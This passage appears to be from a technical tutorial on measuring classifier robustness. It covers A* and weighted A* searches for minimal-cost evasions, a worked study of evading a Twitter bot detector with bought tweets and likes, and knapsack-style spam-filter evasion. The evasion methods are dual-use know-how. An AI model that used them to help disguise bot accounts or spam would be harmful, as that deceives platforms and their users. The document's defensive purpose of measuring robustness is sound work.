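(f(a) − f(b)) / ω(a, b)

over all edges from a to b in the graph. An edge of cost ω then lowers the score by at most ρω, and a path of cost W lowers it by at most ρW. An attacker who starts at x has to lower the score by at least f(x), so W must be at least f(x)/ρ. This gives the admissible heuristic

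h(x) = f(x) / ρ

for a flagged account, and zero for one that passes. It is also consistent, because crossing an edge lowers h by at most (f(a) − f(b))/ρ, which by the definition of ρ is no more than ω(a, b). For a target t below zero, f(x) − t replaces f(x), as before.

With costs of 4, 2, 1 and 1, removing A lowers the score by 0.5 per unit of cost, B by 0.75, C by 1.0 and D by 0.8. So ρ = 1.0 and the estimate at the start is 3.2, while the true minimum is 4, for {B, C, D}. A defender who only wants to know whether an attacker with a budget of 3 can succeed doesn't need to search, because the estimate already exceeds 3 and so rules it out.

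This estimate hardly helps in finding the exact minimum, though. All seven accounts that cost less than 4 to reach have a g + h between 3.2 and 3.9, so A* expands the same seven as uniform-cost search. When every edge cost is a whole number, the remaining cost must be one too, so the search can round every estimate up, for example from 3.2 to 4. The heuristic stays consistent. Several accounts now tie at g + h = 4, so the choice among them matters. Hansen and Zhou (2011), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, recommend taking the one with the lowest h, the one that looks closest to a goal. With this rule A* expands three accounts instead of seven (the start, {B} and either {B, C} or {B, D}) and then returns {B, C, D}.

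The saving can be larger when the graph is unbounded. The toy example in trickster's guide is an account with 15 tweets and 5 likes, which the detector calls a bot as long as it has fewer likes than tweets. Adding a tweet, deleting a tweet or losing a like costs 1, while gaining a like costs 10. The cheapest evasion is to delete ten tweets, for a total cost of 10. The guide runs the search without a heuristic and warns that it covers a lot of the graph. Uniform-cost search must expand all 100 states that cost less than 10 to reach, including 16 with a negative number of likes, which the toy graph doesn't rule out. The score here is tweets minus likes, and it can fall by at most 1 per unit of cost, so h is also tweets minus likes. Deleting a tweet leaves g + h at 10, while every other change raises it to 12 or more. A* therefore deletes one tweet after another and finishes after 10 expansions.

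For linear models ρ is easy to compute, because the score drop on an edge depends only on which feature values change. If each edge cost is a norm distance, ρ can't be larger than the dual norm D, since no step of length ω can lower the score by more than Dω. So f(x)/ρ is at least as large as the distance to the boundary, and often larger. Suppose two neighbouring buckets of a one-hot feature have weights of 0.9 and 0.7. Moving from the first to the second has an L1 length of 2 and lowers the score by 0.2, or 0.1 per unit. The dual norm allows a drop of 0.9 per unit because, unlike ρ, it also covers moves that aren't in the graph, such as switching off the first bit without switching on another.

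### Memory and stopping early

Both algorithms must store every input they generate, so on large graphs they may run out of memory before they run out of time. A billion stored inputs at 100 bytes each would take 100 gigabytes.

If a quick attack has already found an evasion of cost U, the search can discard every new input whose g + h is U or more, because no path through it can lead to a cheaper evasion. Hansen and Zhou use this rule to keep their queue short. A variant called iterative deepening A* saves more memory by storing little more than the current path. It explores all paths whose g + h stays below a limit, then raises the limit and starts again. But it doesn't recognise inputs it has already seen, which is a serious drawback when the attacker can make the same changes in many different orders.

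A search that stops early still gives a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost. Hansen and Zhou show that, with an admissible heuristic, the smallest g + h in the queue is such a bound at every stage. In the unit-cost example, this sum is 1.85 after two expansions, so the minimum is at least 2 because costs are whole numbers. {A, B} is already in the queue at cost 2, so the defender knows it is minimal one expansion before A* returns it.

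### Weighted A*

When exact search is too slow, the defender can give up part of the guarantee for speed. Weighted A* orders the queue by

g(x) + ε h(x)

with a fixed ε above 1. The larger weight favours inputs that seem close to a goal, even if they were expensive to reach. With an admissible h, the evasion it returns costs at most ε times the minimal adversarial cost.

Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in _Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality_, go through the standard proof, which resembles the one for A*. Before the search ends, the queue contains an input n that lies on a minimal-cost path and that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. Its position in the queue is

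g(n) + ε h(n) ≤ ε (g(n) + h(n)) ≤ ε MAC.

The evasion that the search returns has h = 0, so its cost alone determines its position in the queue, and it can leave the queue before n only if that cost is at most ε MAC. Dividing the cost by ε therefore gives the defender a lower bound on the cost of any evasion. If weighted A* with ε = 2 finds an evasion that costs 6, no evasion costs less than 3.

The solutions are usually much closer to optimal than the guaranteed factor. Holte and colleagues tested weights from 1.2 to 16 on 568 problems from automated-planning competitions, with six heuristics. For five of the heuristics, the median solution was optimal at every weight, and for the sixth it was never more than 10% above the optimum. They counted only problems that every combination of weight and heuristic could solve within the time and memory limits, which may have left out the hardest ones.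 Planning problems also differ from evasion, although the bot-detector experiments of Kulynych and colleagues support the same conclusion.

A median guarantees nothing for one particular account, but a defender can get a tighter guarantee than the factor ε from the search itself. When weighted A* finishes, the smallest unweighted g + h left in the queue is a lower bound on the minimum cost. In the four-signal example with unequal costs, take ε = 2 and h = f(x)/ρ without rounding. If ties go to the lowest h, weighted A* expands the start, {B} and {B, C}, then returns {B, C, D} at cost 4. The factor ε alone guarantees only that the minimum is at least 2. But the smallest unweighted sum left in the queue is 3.2, for {C}, and costs are whole numbers, so the minimum must be 4. This proves the answer minimal after three expansions, while ordinary A* with the same heuristic needs seven.

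If the gap between the bounds is still too wide, the search can continue. _ARA*_ (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) starts with a high ε to get an answer quickly, then lowers it as time allows, reusing results from its earlier searches. Hansen and Zhou keep ε fixed and continue searching after the first solution. The best evasion so far gives an upper bound that can only fall, while the queue gives a lower bound that rises. The answer is exact when the two bounds meet.

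Multiplying a consistent heuristic by ε generally makes it inconsistent, so weighted A* may expand an input before finding the cheapest path to it. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020) notes that the factor-ε guarantee holds even if the search never expands an input twice, as long as the original heuristic is consistent. If the original heuristic is inconsistent, the search must be able to re-expand inputs, and the number of re-expansions grows exponentially in the worst case.

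### Non-linear models

Neural networks and other non-linear models usually have no formula for the distance to the decision boundary, but A* keeps its guarantee if the defender can compute a proven lower bound on that distance.

One kind of bound uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L ‖a − b‖

for all a and b in S. The score can't fall faster than L per unit of distance, so f(x)/L is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. L takes the place of the dual norm in the linear formula, and a single L for the whole space also makes the heuristic consistent. The difficulty is that L has to cover the steepest part of the model, wherever that is. If most of the model is much flatter, or if the defender can prove only a very high value of L, the estimate is tiny and A* turns back into uniform-cost search. A separate constant for the neighbourhood of each input gives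 higher estimates, but each one is valid only up to the edge of its neighbourhood, and the estimates may no longer be consistent.

Formal verification can also provide an admissible estimate. If a verifier proves that no point within distance d of x passes the goal test, then d is admissible at x. The bound can be very tight, but A* needs one for every input it generates, and a single query may take a long time. Kulynych and colleagues add that existing methods usually apply only to p-norm costs, with each feature confined to an interval.

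The score-per-cost heuristic carries over in principle to nonlinear classifiers, because its proof doesn't assume linearity. But ρ must be the maximum score drop per unit cost over all edges, or a proven upper bound on it. Measuring a sample of edges isn't enough, because the sample may miss the steepest one, making ρ too low and the estimate of the remaining cost too high.

A much cheaper idea is to pretend that the model is linear near x. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score after a small change Δ by f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes in each direction. Putting the gradient in place of the weights gives the estimate

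|f(x)| / (dual norm of ∇f(x)).

This estimate can be too high because the model's score may get steeper on the way to the boundary. For example, a model with one feature z and the score f(z) = 1 − z² has a boundary at z = 1. At z = 0.1, the score is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2, so the Taylor estimate is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, but the true distance is 0.9. An A* search with this estimate could return a longer route before it explores the shortest one. The estimate is useless for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

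Kulynych and colleagues tried the Taylor estimate on a support vector machine that detects bots and has a curved boundary, and every evasion that A* found was minimal. They knew this only because they had also run uniform-cost search, the computation that the estimate was supposed to avoid. Without that check, an evasion found by a Taylor-guided search gives only an upper bound, as with any other attack. But if the search puts visited inputs back in the queue when it finds shorter paths to them, the smallest g in the queue, with no estimate added, is always a valid lower bound, though usually a weak one.

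## A full example: a Twitter-bot detector

The bot detector that Kulynych and colleagues attacked is linear, so the distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, and A* search finds the true minimum costs. The searches are also short enough that uniform-cost search can check those costs.

### The accounts and the detector

The data come from *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users* (Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft), which divides accounts into four bands by popularity. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the data were collected and labelled. The researchers recorded public activity for 30 days in April 2016, and four undergraduates then labelled accounts by hand as bot or human. All four agreed on 93% of the accounts in the least popular band. "Bot" here means any account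 that consistently uses automation, harmful or not.

Kulynych and colleagues report results for 1,289 accounts, which they describe as having under 1,000 followers. These are probably the accounts in the least popular band reported by Gilani and colleagues, which has almost the same number of accounts and a range of 900 to 1,100 followers. If so, the sample has no accounts with only a handful of followers, such as newly created bots.

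The detector uses twelve features. Six are counts: tweets, retweets, replies, favourites, lists and URLs. The others are the account's age, the average number of likes and of retweets per tweet, the size of attached content, the kinds of app that posted the tweets, and the number of apps. Kulynych and colleagues left out the ratio of followers to friends, the ratio of favourites to tweets, and tweet frequency. They needed the original tweets to work out how a change would affect these features, and couldn't obtain them for compliance reasons. A working detector would probably keep such ratios. An attacker who deleted tweets to look more human would also change two of them, and this experiment doesn't show whether that would make evasion harder or easier.

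They cut each of the 11 numerical features into 20 quantile buckets and one-hot encoded the result. They used two bits for each of the six kinds of app, for a total of at most 11 × 20 + 12 = 232 bits. They then trained a logistic regression on 1,160 accounts, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the other 129. It classified 88% of them correctly, against a baseline of 65%. With so few test accounts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the result can't distinguish this model from one with similar accuracy.

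The attacks start from the 41 test accounts that the detector labelled as bots. The detector's accuracy of 88% implies about 15 mistakes in the whole test set, so a few of these 41 accounts may not be bots.

### The permitted changes

Each edge of the transformation graph moves one numerical feature up or down by one bucket, or adds or removes one kind of app. An account therefore has at most 28 possible changes at each step (two for each of the 11 numerical features and one for each of the six apps). The graph has up to 20¹¹ × 2⁶ states, or about 10¹⁶. Every edge costs 2, so the number of changes is half the path cost.

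One change can take very different amounts of work. The top bucket for tweets runs from 56 to 766, so moving down from it may mean deleting anywhere from one tweet to more than 700. Moving up one bucket in age can mean waiting three months. The number of changes also depends on using 20 buckets, since a single change would span a wider range of values if the buckets were coarser.

The graph contains some edges that no attacker could use, such as those that make an account younger. These edges can only lower the computed minimum, so the guarantee still holds. A subtler problem is that the kinds of app and the number of apps are separate features, although adding an app should change both. In the examples Kulynych and colleagues print, the number of apps never changes, even when an account goes from one kind of app to two, so some of these accounts may have contradictory features.

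### One account, step by step

The paper prints ten flagged accounts next to their minimal-cost evasions. The first account posted from a browser, a mobile app and something in the category "other". It had 6 or 7 tweets and between 52 and 208 favourites, and the detector gave it a probability of 0.12 of being human. The cheapest evasion has two changes:

1. Stop using the "other" app.
2. Move favourites up one bucket, to between 208 and 476.

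The probability of "human" rises to 0.54, so the account passes. The two changes lower the linear score, where a positive value means "bot", from 1.99 to −0.18. No single change lowers it by 1.99, and uniform-cost search has to examine at most 28 neighbouring accounts to prove this. An attacker who wants a 75% probability of "human" needs a score of −1.10, which is another 0.92 lower, so two changes of this kind are not enough.

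The hardest of the ten accounts needs seven changes to go from a probability of 0.004 to 0.501. It drops "other", adds a mobile app and a social-network app, and has fewer tweets, more replies, a greater age and fewer URLs. Each change lowers the score by 0.78 on average, compared with 1.08 for the first account, because the most effective changes soon run out. An attacker can drop an app only once, for example. The proof is also much longer, because the search has to rule out every account within six changes of the start, and there are up to about 790,000 of them.

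All ten evasions change the list of apps. This is less surprising given that Gilani and colleagues showed their annotators which apps each account used, because the apps can reveal automation. The detector has presumably learned part of the annotators' rule for labeling accounts.

It also makes the cost assigned to these changes doubtful. Five of the ten accounts posted only through automation or marketing tools, and to evade detection they switch to posting only from mobile or social-network apps. Kulynych and colleagues assume that a bot remains a bot whatever its features. But an account that actually stopped automated posting would no longer be a bot by the definition used for the labels. To remain one, it would have to run its automation through an ordinary app or disguise where its posts come from, and either may take much more effort than a cost of one unit suggests.

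### How many changes evasion took

Flipping the decision took 2.2 changes on average (standard deviation 1.6), and reaching 75% confidence took 3.9 (standard deviation 2.7). The ten printed accounts are harder than most, since they need 4.4 changes on average to flip the decision.

These figures are exact minimums for the 41 accounts in this graph, but those accounts are a small sample of Twitter's bots. The standard errors are about 0.25 and 0.4 changes, so the averages for similar accounts could plausibly range from 1.7 to 2.7 and from 3.1 to 4.7. Even 2.7 and 4.7 changes are few for a detector with 88% accuracy.

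### Why the continuous distance was so much smaller

Kulynych and colleagues also computed each account's L1 distance to the decision boundary as though its features were continuous. The minimal adversarial cost was up to 26 times this distance in the basic attack and up to 486 times in the high-confidence attack. They conclude that the continuous measure greatly underestimates robustness when inputs are discrete.

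There are two reasons for the gap. One is the encoding. Fractional changes can lower the score by up to D, the largest weight, per unit of L1 cost, but permitted changes by only up to ρ. The continuous distance is f(x)/D, and so

MAC(x) / (f(x)/D) = (D/ρ) × MAC(x) / (f(x)/ρ).

The factor D/ρ is the effect of the encoding and is the same for every account. It can be large if all the permitted changes are between neighbouring buckets with similar weights. For the apps, though, it may be close to 1, because the penalty on large weights tends to give the two bits of a yes/no feature equal and opposite weights, say 0.8 and −0.8. Switching from the first bit to the second lowers the score by 1.6 and changes the bits by a total of 2. That is a reduction of 0.8 per unit of change, as much as any fractional change to those bits could achieve.

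The rest of the gap, MAC(x) / (f(x)/ρ), arises because changes are indivisible and only a limited number of the best ones are available. An account just on the bot side of the boundary may have a continuous distance of almost zero, but crossing the boundary still takes one whole change, at a cost of 2. If the continuous distance is 0.077, the ratio is 2/0.077, or about 26.

The published averages roughly show how much each reason contributes. The average path cost was 2 × 2.2 = 4.4, and the average continuous distance was 2.18, so the typical ratio was about 2. The second factor is never below 1, so no account's D/ρ can exceed its ratio. If the two averages cover the same accounts, D/ρ is at most about 2, and indivisible changes must account for a factor of at least 13 out of the 26.

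The ratio of 486 is harder to explain. Every flagged account needs at least one change, and none had a ratio above 26 in the basic attack, so every continuous distance was at least 2/26, or 0.077. The distance to the 75% mark is larger still. A ratio of 486 would then require a path cost of at least 37, or 19 changes, in a group whose average was 3.9. One such outlier is arithmetically possible, but it would account for most of the reported spread. More likely, the comparison also included accounts that the detector already called human with less than 75% confidence. Such an account can be extremely close to the 75% mark and still need one whole change to cross it. In that case, the ratio of 486 is very weak evidence of how robust the detector is.

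### How fast the search was

In the basic attack, A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search. The saving was largest when the evasion needed many changes, and when it needed only a few, both algorithms explored about as much of the graph. The high-confidence attack took up to 100 times as long as the basic one, and in it A* expanded between 2 and 31 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search.

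Uniform-cost search sometimes finished first despite needing more expansions, which Kulynych and colleagues attributed to their Python implementation. Their code, spring-epfl's *trickster* (2018), is public and includes a command that downloads the data, so others can repeat the comparison. But the lab has archived the project, and it requires Python 3.6.

The choice of norm mattered more. As the previous section explained, only the L1 estimate was larger on average than the cost of one edge. Under L∞, and to a lesser extent L2, a hypothetical attacker who can change bits by fractions benefits from spreading a small change over all of the roughly 200 bits, which makes the boundary seem very close. Spreading the change has no such benefit under L1, so L1 best matches a real attacker, who changes one feature at a time.

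Weighted A* reduced runtime much more, by three orders of magnitude with ε = 5. Kulynych and colleagues tried weights of 2, 3, 5 and 10. In the basic attack, every evasion they found had the minimum cost. In the high-confidence attack, a few cost more, but never more than 1.2 times the minimum. Since a worse path has at least one extra change, a ratio of 1.2 requires a minimum of at least five changes, for example when the search finds six instead of five. In an earlier version of the paper, they tried weights up to 1000, and the highest cost was only 1.5 times the minimum.

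The formal guarantee is almost useless at these weights. If weighted A* with ε = 5 finds an evasion with two changes, the minimum is guaranteed to be at least 0.4 changes, but any flagged account needs at least one. The guarantee adds nothing for evasions of up to five changes, which covers most of these accounts. The evidence that the fast search found true minimums comes from comparing it with exact search. A defender who skips the exact search doesn't have that evidence, though the estimates left in the queue may happen to give a better bound.

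Hill climbing gave equally good results without any guarantee. This variant of A* keeps only the best-scoring account at each step, so it can't go back. It was much faster than A*. All its evasions in the basic attack were minimal, and those in the high-confidence attack cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. A linear detector with equal costs is an easy case for hill climbing. Each change lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the attacker has done, so taking the largest drop first is usually right. Hill climbing can still go wrong when moving one bucket lowers the score only slightly but moving to the next lowers it a lot. The detector's simplicity also allows an exact method faster than A*, so the speeds reported here are not the best available for linear models.

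Greedy search is less dependable outside this example. Kireev and colleagues compared their own greedy attack with uniform-cost search on a mix of linear and non-linear models, with costs in dollars. The median greedy evasion had the minimum cost, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum. Even on the linear bot detector, A* with random numbers in place of the heuristic returned evasions that cost up to 11 times the minimum.

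The only non-linear model in the search experiments was the support vector machine already mentioned, whose RBF kernel gives it a curved boundary. Its accuracy was also 88%. On this model, all the evasions that A* found with the Taylor estimate were minimal. A* expanded far fewer nodes than uniform-cost search but took just as long, because each estimate requires the model's gradient. It was faster only with weights above 2.

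### What evasion would cost in dollars

Kulynych and colleagues then restricted the attacker to changes that online services sold. A ghost-written tweet or reply cost about $2, and a like or retweet about $0.025. The attacker could raise four features (tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet) but could not lower any of them or change the list of apps.

| Attack | Accounts that can evade | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
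|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the decision | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| Reach 75% confidence | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

For the remaining accounts, no adversarial example can be reached in this graph. The detector had classified most of them with high confidence. When the probability of "bot" was above roughly 80%, even the basic attack rarely had a solution.

The averages exclude these accounts, so the two rows are hard to compare. The highest cost is lower in the high-confidence attack, even though reaching 75% confidence can never cost less than flipping the decision for the same account. The account that needed $281.6 to flip must therefore be missing from the second row. If the percentages refer to the 41 flagged accounts, the average of $57.6 covers only about eight of them.

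The dollar costs are lower bounds because the graph's cost for a move between buckets is based on the distance from the current value to the lower end of the new bucket. For example, an account with 14 tweets is in the bucket for more than 13 and up to 16. The next bucket begins just above 16, so the graph's cost for the move is that of two tweets, or $4. The attacker actually needs 17 tweets and has to buy three, for $6. Moving up to the bucket after that, which begins just above 20, adds $8 in the graph, for a total of $12, but the attacker has to buy seven tweets, for $14.

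The bound may be much looser for likes and retweets because these features are averages. Raising the average by one like on an account with 50 tweets takes 50 likes, which cost $1.25. The paper describes multiplying the change in the feature's value by the price, which would give only $0.025. The lowest cost in the table is $0.02, slightly less than the $0.025 price of a single like. Pricing the change in the average could explain this, but so could rounding.

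The bound can fail if a purchase also changes another feature. For example, a new tweet that nobody likes lowers the average number of likes per tweet. If a lower average makes the detector more likely to classify the account as human, the attacker gets this second change for free, and the true cost could be below the computed one.

The prices are also out of date. A language model can now write a passable tweet for well under a cent, so $2 is too high for a lower bound. A defender would have to rerun the search with current prices before relying on any of these amounts.

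Later work suggests a simple defence against this attacker, which is to remove the four features from the detector's input. Kireev and colleagues used over 3,400 accounts from the same collection, with the same four features and prices. When they removed those features, average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. Without them, the attacker's purchases have no effect on the detector. Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better defence on this dataset and tested their own only on their other two datasets.

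### Whether the evasions fool other models

The searches use the detector's weights, which a real attacker may not know, so Kulynych and colleagues tested the evasions they had found for the logistic regression on four other models trained on the same data. The table shows how many of these evasions the other models also labelled as human.

| Model | Accuracy | Basic evasions that transfer | High-confidence evasions that transfer |
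|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2,000 and 500 neurons | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Neural network, 20 and 10 neurons | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 88% | 73% | 100% |

A basic evasion stops as soon as the logistic regression classifies the account as human, often with a probability just above 50%. Other models have slightly different decision boundaries, so they still classify many of these accounts as bots. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that the evasions with the fewest changes often exploit a weakness of one model, while high-confidence evasions need more changes, which make the accounts resemble the human accounts in the training data.

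An attacker without the weights could therefore train a substitute model and aim for 75% confidence. That takes 3.9 changes on average instead of 2.2, so keeping the weights secret adds fewer than two changes to a fairly reliable attack. This assumes that the attacker has the defender's training data, since all the models here were trained on the same data. The transfer rates may also be somewhat too high, because the weaker models probably misclassified some of the bots as human before any change, and the paper doesn't mention excluding these.

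For the other four models, an evasion that transfers gives only an upper bound on the minimal adversarial cost. The neural network with 20 and 10 neurons stopped 62% of the basic evasions, but this doesn't show that it is more robust than the logistic regression. It may have evasions of its own with an equally low cost, and finding them would take a separate search.

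## How hard the problem is, and shortcuts for linear models

Graph search works for any classifier, as long as the defender can list the permitted changes and their costs. But it makes little use of how the classifier computes its score, and some classifiers are simple enough for a much faster exact method. The table gives a suitable method for each type of model, assuming each feature can change independently.

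| Classifier | Costs | Exact method | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all equal | sort the changes by score drop | one sort |
| Linear | unequal | dynamic programming or an integer program | grows with the size of the costs |
| Single decision tree | any cost per feature | one pass from the leaves to the root | proportional to the size of the tree |
| Neural network | equal or unequal | satisfiability or mixed-integer solver | exponential in the worst case |

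### From linear models to neural networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer certain questions about their decisions. One question is whether flipping at most k bits of a given binary input can change the model's label. The smallest k for which this is possible is the distance to a minimal adversarial example, measured by the number of flipped bits.

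For linear classifiers, which Barceló and colleagues call perceptrons, finding a minimal adversarial example takes little more than a sort. Flipping bit i of a flagged input lowers the score by wᵢ if the bit is 1 and by −wᵢ if it is 0. The algorithm sorts the flips by this drop, largest first, and makes them in order until the label changes. No set of k flips can lower the score by more than the k largest drops, so if those don't change the label, no other k flips will. In the four-signal example, the account's score must drop by 3.2 to change the label. The largest single drop is 2.0, so one flip isn't enough. The two largest add up to 3.5, so the minimum is two flips.

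Sorting also works for one-hot categories if switching to any value counts as one change. The drop for a category is the weight of its current value minus the lowest weight among the alternatives. Sorting doesn't work in general when a feature moves one bucket at a time, because a large drop may be two buckets away, which counts as two changes.

The second easy case is the free binary decision diagram, a generalisation of the decision tree. It asks a series of yes/no questions about the input, never asking about the same feature twice on one path, and each path ends in a label. The algorithm works backwards from the ends. An end with the desired label has a value of 0, and an end with the current label has a value of infinity. The value of any other node u is

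m(u) = min( [xᵤ = 1] + m(u₀), [xᵤ = 0] + m(u₁) ),

where u₀ and u₁ are the nodes that follow the answers 0 and 1, and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Following the input's actual answer is free, and following the other answer costs one flip. The value at the root is the minimum. Unequal costs are no harder here. Replacing the 1 with the cost of flipping that feature still gives the exact minimum, because no path charges for a feature twice. Ensembles are harder, since one change has to suit many trees at once.

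For multilayer perceptrons, the basic kind of neural network, Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete. They did so by turning a known hard problem, vertex cover, into an evasion problem. A vertex cover is a set of points in a network of points and lines that touches every line, and the task is to decide whether one with at most k points exists. Give the classifier one input bit per point, and let it output 1 only if every line has at least one end switched on. One hidden layer is enough for this. For a line between points u and v, the neuron

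max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ)

equals 1 if both ends are off and 0 otherwise, and the output is 1 only if all these neurons are 0. Starting with every bit off, the fewest flips that change the label equal the size of the smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, that is 2. A method that always found the minimum number of flips quickly would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP.

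Deciding whether a network has an evasion with k flips is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, because anyone can count the flips in a claimed evasion and run the network on it. But no method can quickly decide this for every network unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. When no such evasion exists, there is also no known way to write a short, easily checked proof of that for every network. This is why lower bounds on the number of flips needed are much harder to get than upper bounds.

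NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks and inputs grow, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a particular network and account. With 100 binary features, proving that an evasion with four flips is minimal means ruling out about 167,000 smaller combinations, which is easy even if the model is a black box. For seven flips, the number rises to about 1.3 billion. A trained network may also be much more regular than one built to encode a vertex-cover problem.

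The worst case seems to get harder as networks get deeper. Barceló and colleagues also studied the problem with k treated as a small number separate from the size of the network, and with limits on the precision of the weights. If a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strict, as they assume, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result doesn't predict how much longer the search would take on a particular deep network.

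### Unequal costs and the knapsack problem

The fast algorithm for perceptrons relies on every flip counting equally toward the total the attacker minimizes. If some changes count more than others, the attacker must find the set with the smallest total whose score drops add up to at least the required amount. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag with the most valuable items that a weight limit allows. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that it is NP-hard for naive Bayes, which is a linear model because it adds up one contribution per feature, the log odds of spam given that feature's value.

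The shortcut of taking the changes with the largest score drop per unit of cost first can miss the minimum-cost attack. Suppose an account needs a drop of 1.9. One change gives 1.0 at a cost of 1, and another gives 1.9 at a cost of 2. The first has the better ratio, 1.0 against 0.95, so an attacker using the shortcut makes that change first and must then add the second, for a total cost of 3. The second change alone would be enough, at a cost of 2. Taking the best ratio first would be optimal if the attacker could make fractions of a change, so the difficulty comes from having to make whole changes.

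When costs are small whole numbers, dynamic programming gives the exact answer. For each feature i and each value v it could take, let dᵢ(v) be the score drop and kᵢ(v) the cost, both zero if the feature stays as it is. Let Gᵢ(c) be the largest drop that the attacker can achieve with the first i features and a budget of c. Then G₀(c) = 0 and

Gᵢ(c) = max [ Gᵢ₋₁(c − kᵢ(v)) + dᵢ(v) ] over all values v with kᵢ(v) ≤ c.

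The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest c whose entry in the final row, which includes all n features, reaches the required drop. For the four-signal account with costs of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the final row is as follows.

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

The account needs a drop of 3.2 to pass, and the minimum budget for that is 4. No smaller budget works, because the entry for a budget of 3 is below 3.2. An attacker who wants 75% confidence needs a drop of 4.30, and the same row gives a minimum budget of 7.

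The work is at most the number of budgets times the total number of feature values. This is compatible with NP-hardness because the number of budgets grows with the costs. Costs between 1 and 10 make a small table, but costs specified to twelve digits could make one too large to store. In that case, a defender can round every cost down to a coarser unit, which gives a lower bound on the minimum instead of its exact value.

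Kulynych and colleagues used graph search for their bot detector, but this table would give the same minimums with much less computation. The detector is linear, its features move independently, and every one-bucket move counts as one change, so the number of changes to a feature is the number of buckets it moves. The features have 232 possible values in total, so for an account that needs seven changes, filling in the table takes at most 8 × 232 = 1,856 additions, while uniform-cost search might have to rule out about 790,000 accounts. Hill climbing can miss a large drop in the detector's score that lies behind a small one, but the table can't, because it includes every bucket a feature could end up in.

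Dalvi and colleagues instead divided the score into small steps and built a table of the lowest cost of each possible drop. This works for costs of any size but makes the result approximate, though they note that finer steps can give any desired precision. To keep a guarantee, a defender could round every drop up and the required drop down. This can only make evasion look easier, so the result is a lower bound on the minimum cost. Rounding the opposite way gives a real evasion, whose cost is an upper bound. If the two bounds agree, they equal the minimum cost.

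They also wrote the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables. A variable δᵢᵥ is 1 if the attacker changes feature i to value v and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the total cost Σ kᵢ(v) δᵢᵥ, subject to two conditions:

- the drops Σ dᵢ(v) δᵢᵥ add up to at least the required amount
- each feature changes to at most one new value.

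Standard solvers accept further linear constraints, so this form can handle some linked features. For example, if signal C can be removed only after D, the extra constraint is δ_C ≤ δ_D.

A* is still useful when the effects or costs of changes depend on each other in ways that are hard to write as linear constraints. For example, one purchase may alter several features by amounts that depend on the account's current state, or an early step may make later ones cheaper. The defender only needs to supply a function that lists the accounts reachable in one step and the cost of reaching each. The classifier's score can also be non-linear, although A* is then faster than uniform-cost search only if it has a proven lower bound on the remaining cost.

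### Evading spam filters with and without the weights

Dalvi and colleagues studied evasion as a game. The spammer makes the lowest-cost change that gets a message through, unless it costs more than the message is worth, and the filter's owner then adapts the filter to that strategy. Dalvi and colleagues first checked whether achieving the required drop in the filter's score would exceed the spammer's budget even at the best drop per unit of cost. If it would, no evasion is within budget, and there is no need to solve the knapsack problem. This check uses the same bound as the heuristic f(x)/ρ in graph search.

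They tested the game on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of these before any tampering. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, each at the same cost, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the attack missed only 93, but it was given the exact changes the spammer could make and their costs.

The experiment also shows that the NP-hardness of the knapsack problem can matter little in practice. When every word had the same cost, the spammer's best strategy was to add words in order of their effect on the score, and a computer from 2004 took less than 5 milliseconds per message to compute it. When a word's cost depended on its length, the computation took about 500 milliseconds.

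A real spammer doesn't usually have the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek therefore studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see whether the filter blocks them. They asked how close such an attacker can get to the minimal adversarial cost if the number of queries may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. For linear classifiers, they proved two guarantees:

- If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero.
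- If the features are Boolean and every change costs the same, the attacker can get within a factor of 2.

With continuous features, the attacker only needs to estimate the weights and then change the single feature with the best ratio of weight to cost. This doesn't work with Boolean features, because each can change only once. To find out whether a Boolean feature even matters, the attacker needs two messages that differ only in that feature and get different labels, and Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete.

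Their Boolean algorithm avoids this problem without learning all the weights. It starts from a legitimate message, which passes the filter but differs from the spam in many words. It then undoes any difference that isn't needed to pass, and replaces two differences with one wherever the message still passes, until neither step is possible. The result has at most twice the minimum number of differences. If an evasion with fewer than half as many existed, at least one of its differences would do more to get the message past the filter than some pair in the current message, and the algorithm would have found that swap. This argument holds only when all differences have equal cost, and they gave no such guarantee for Boolean features with unequal costs.

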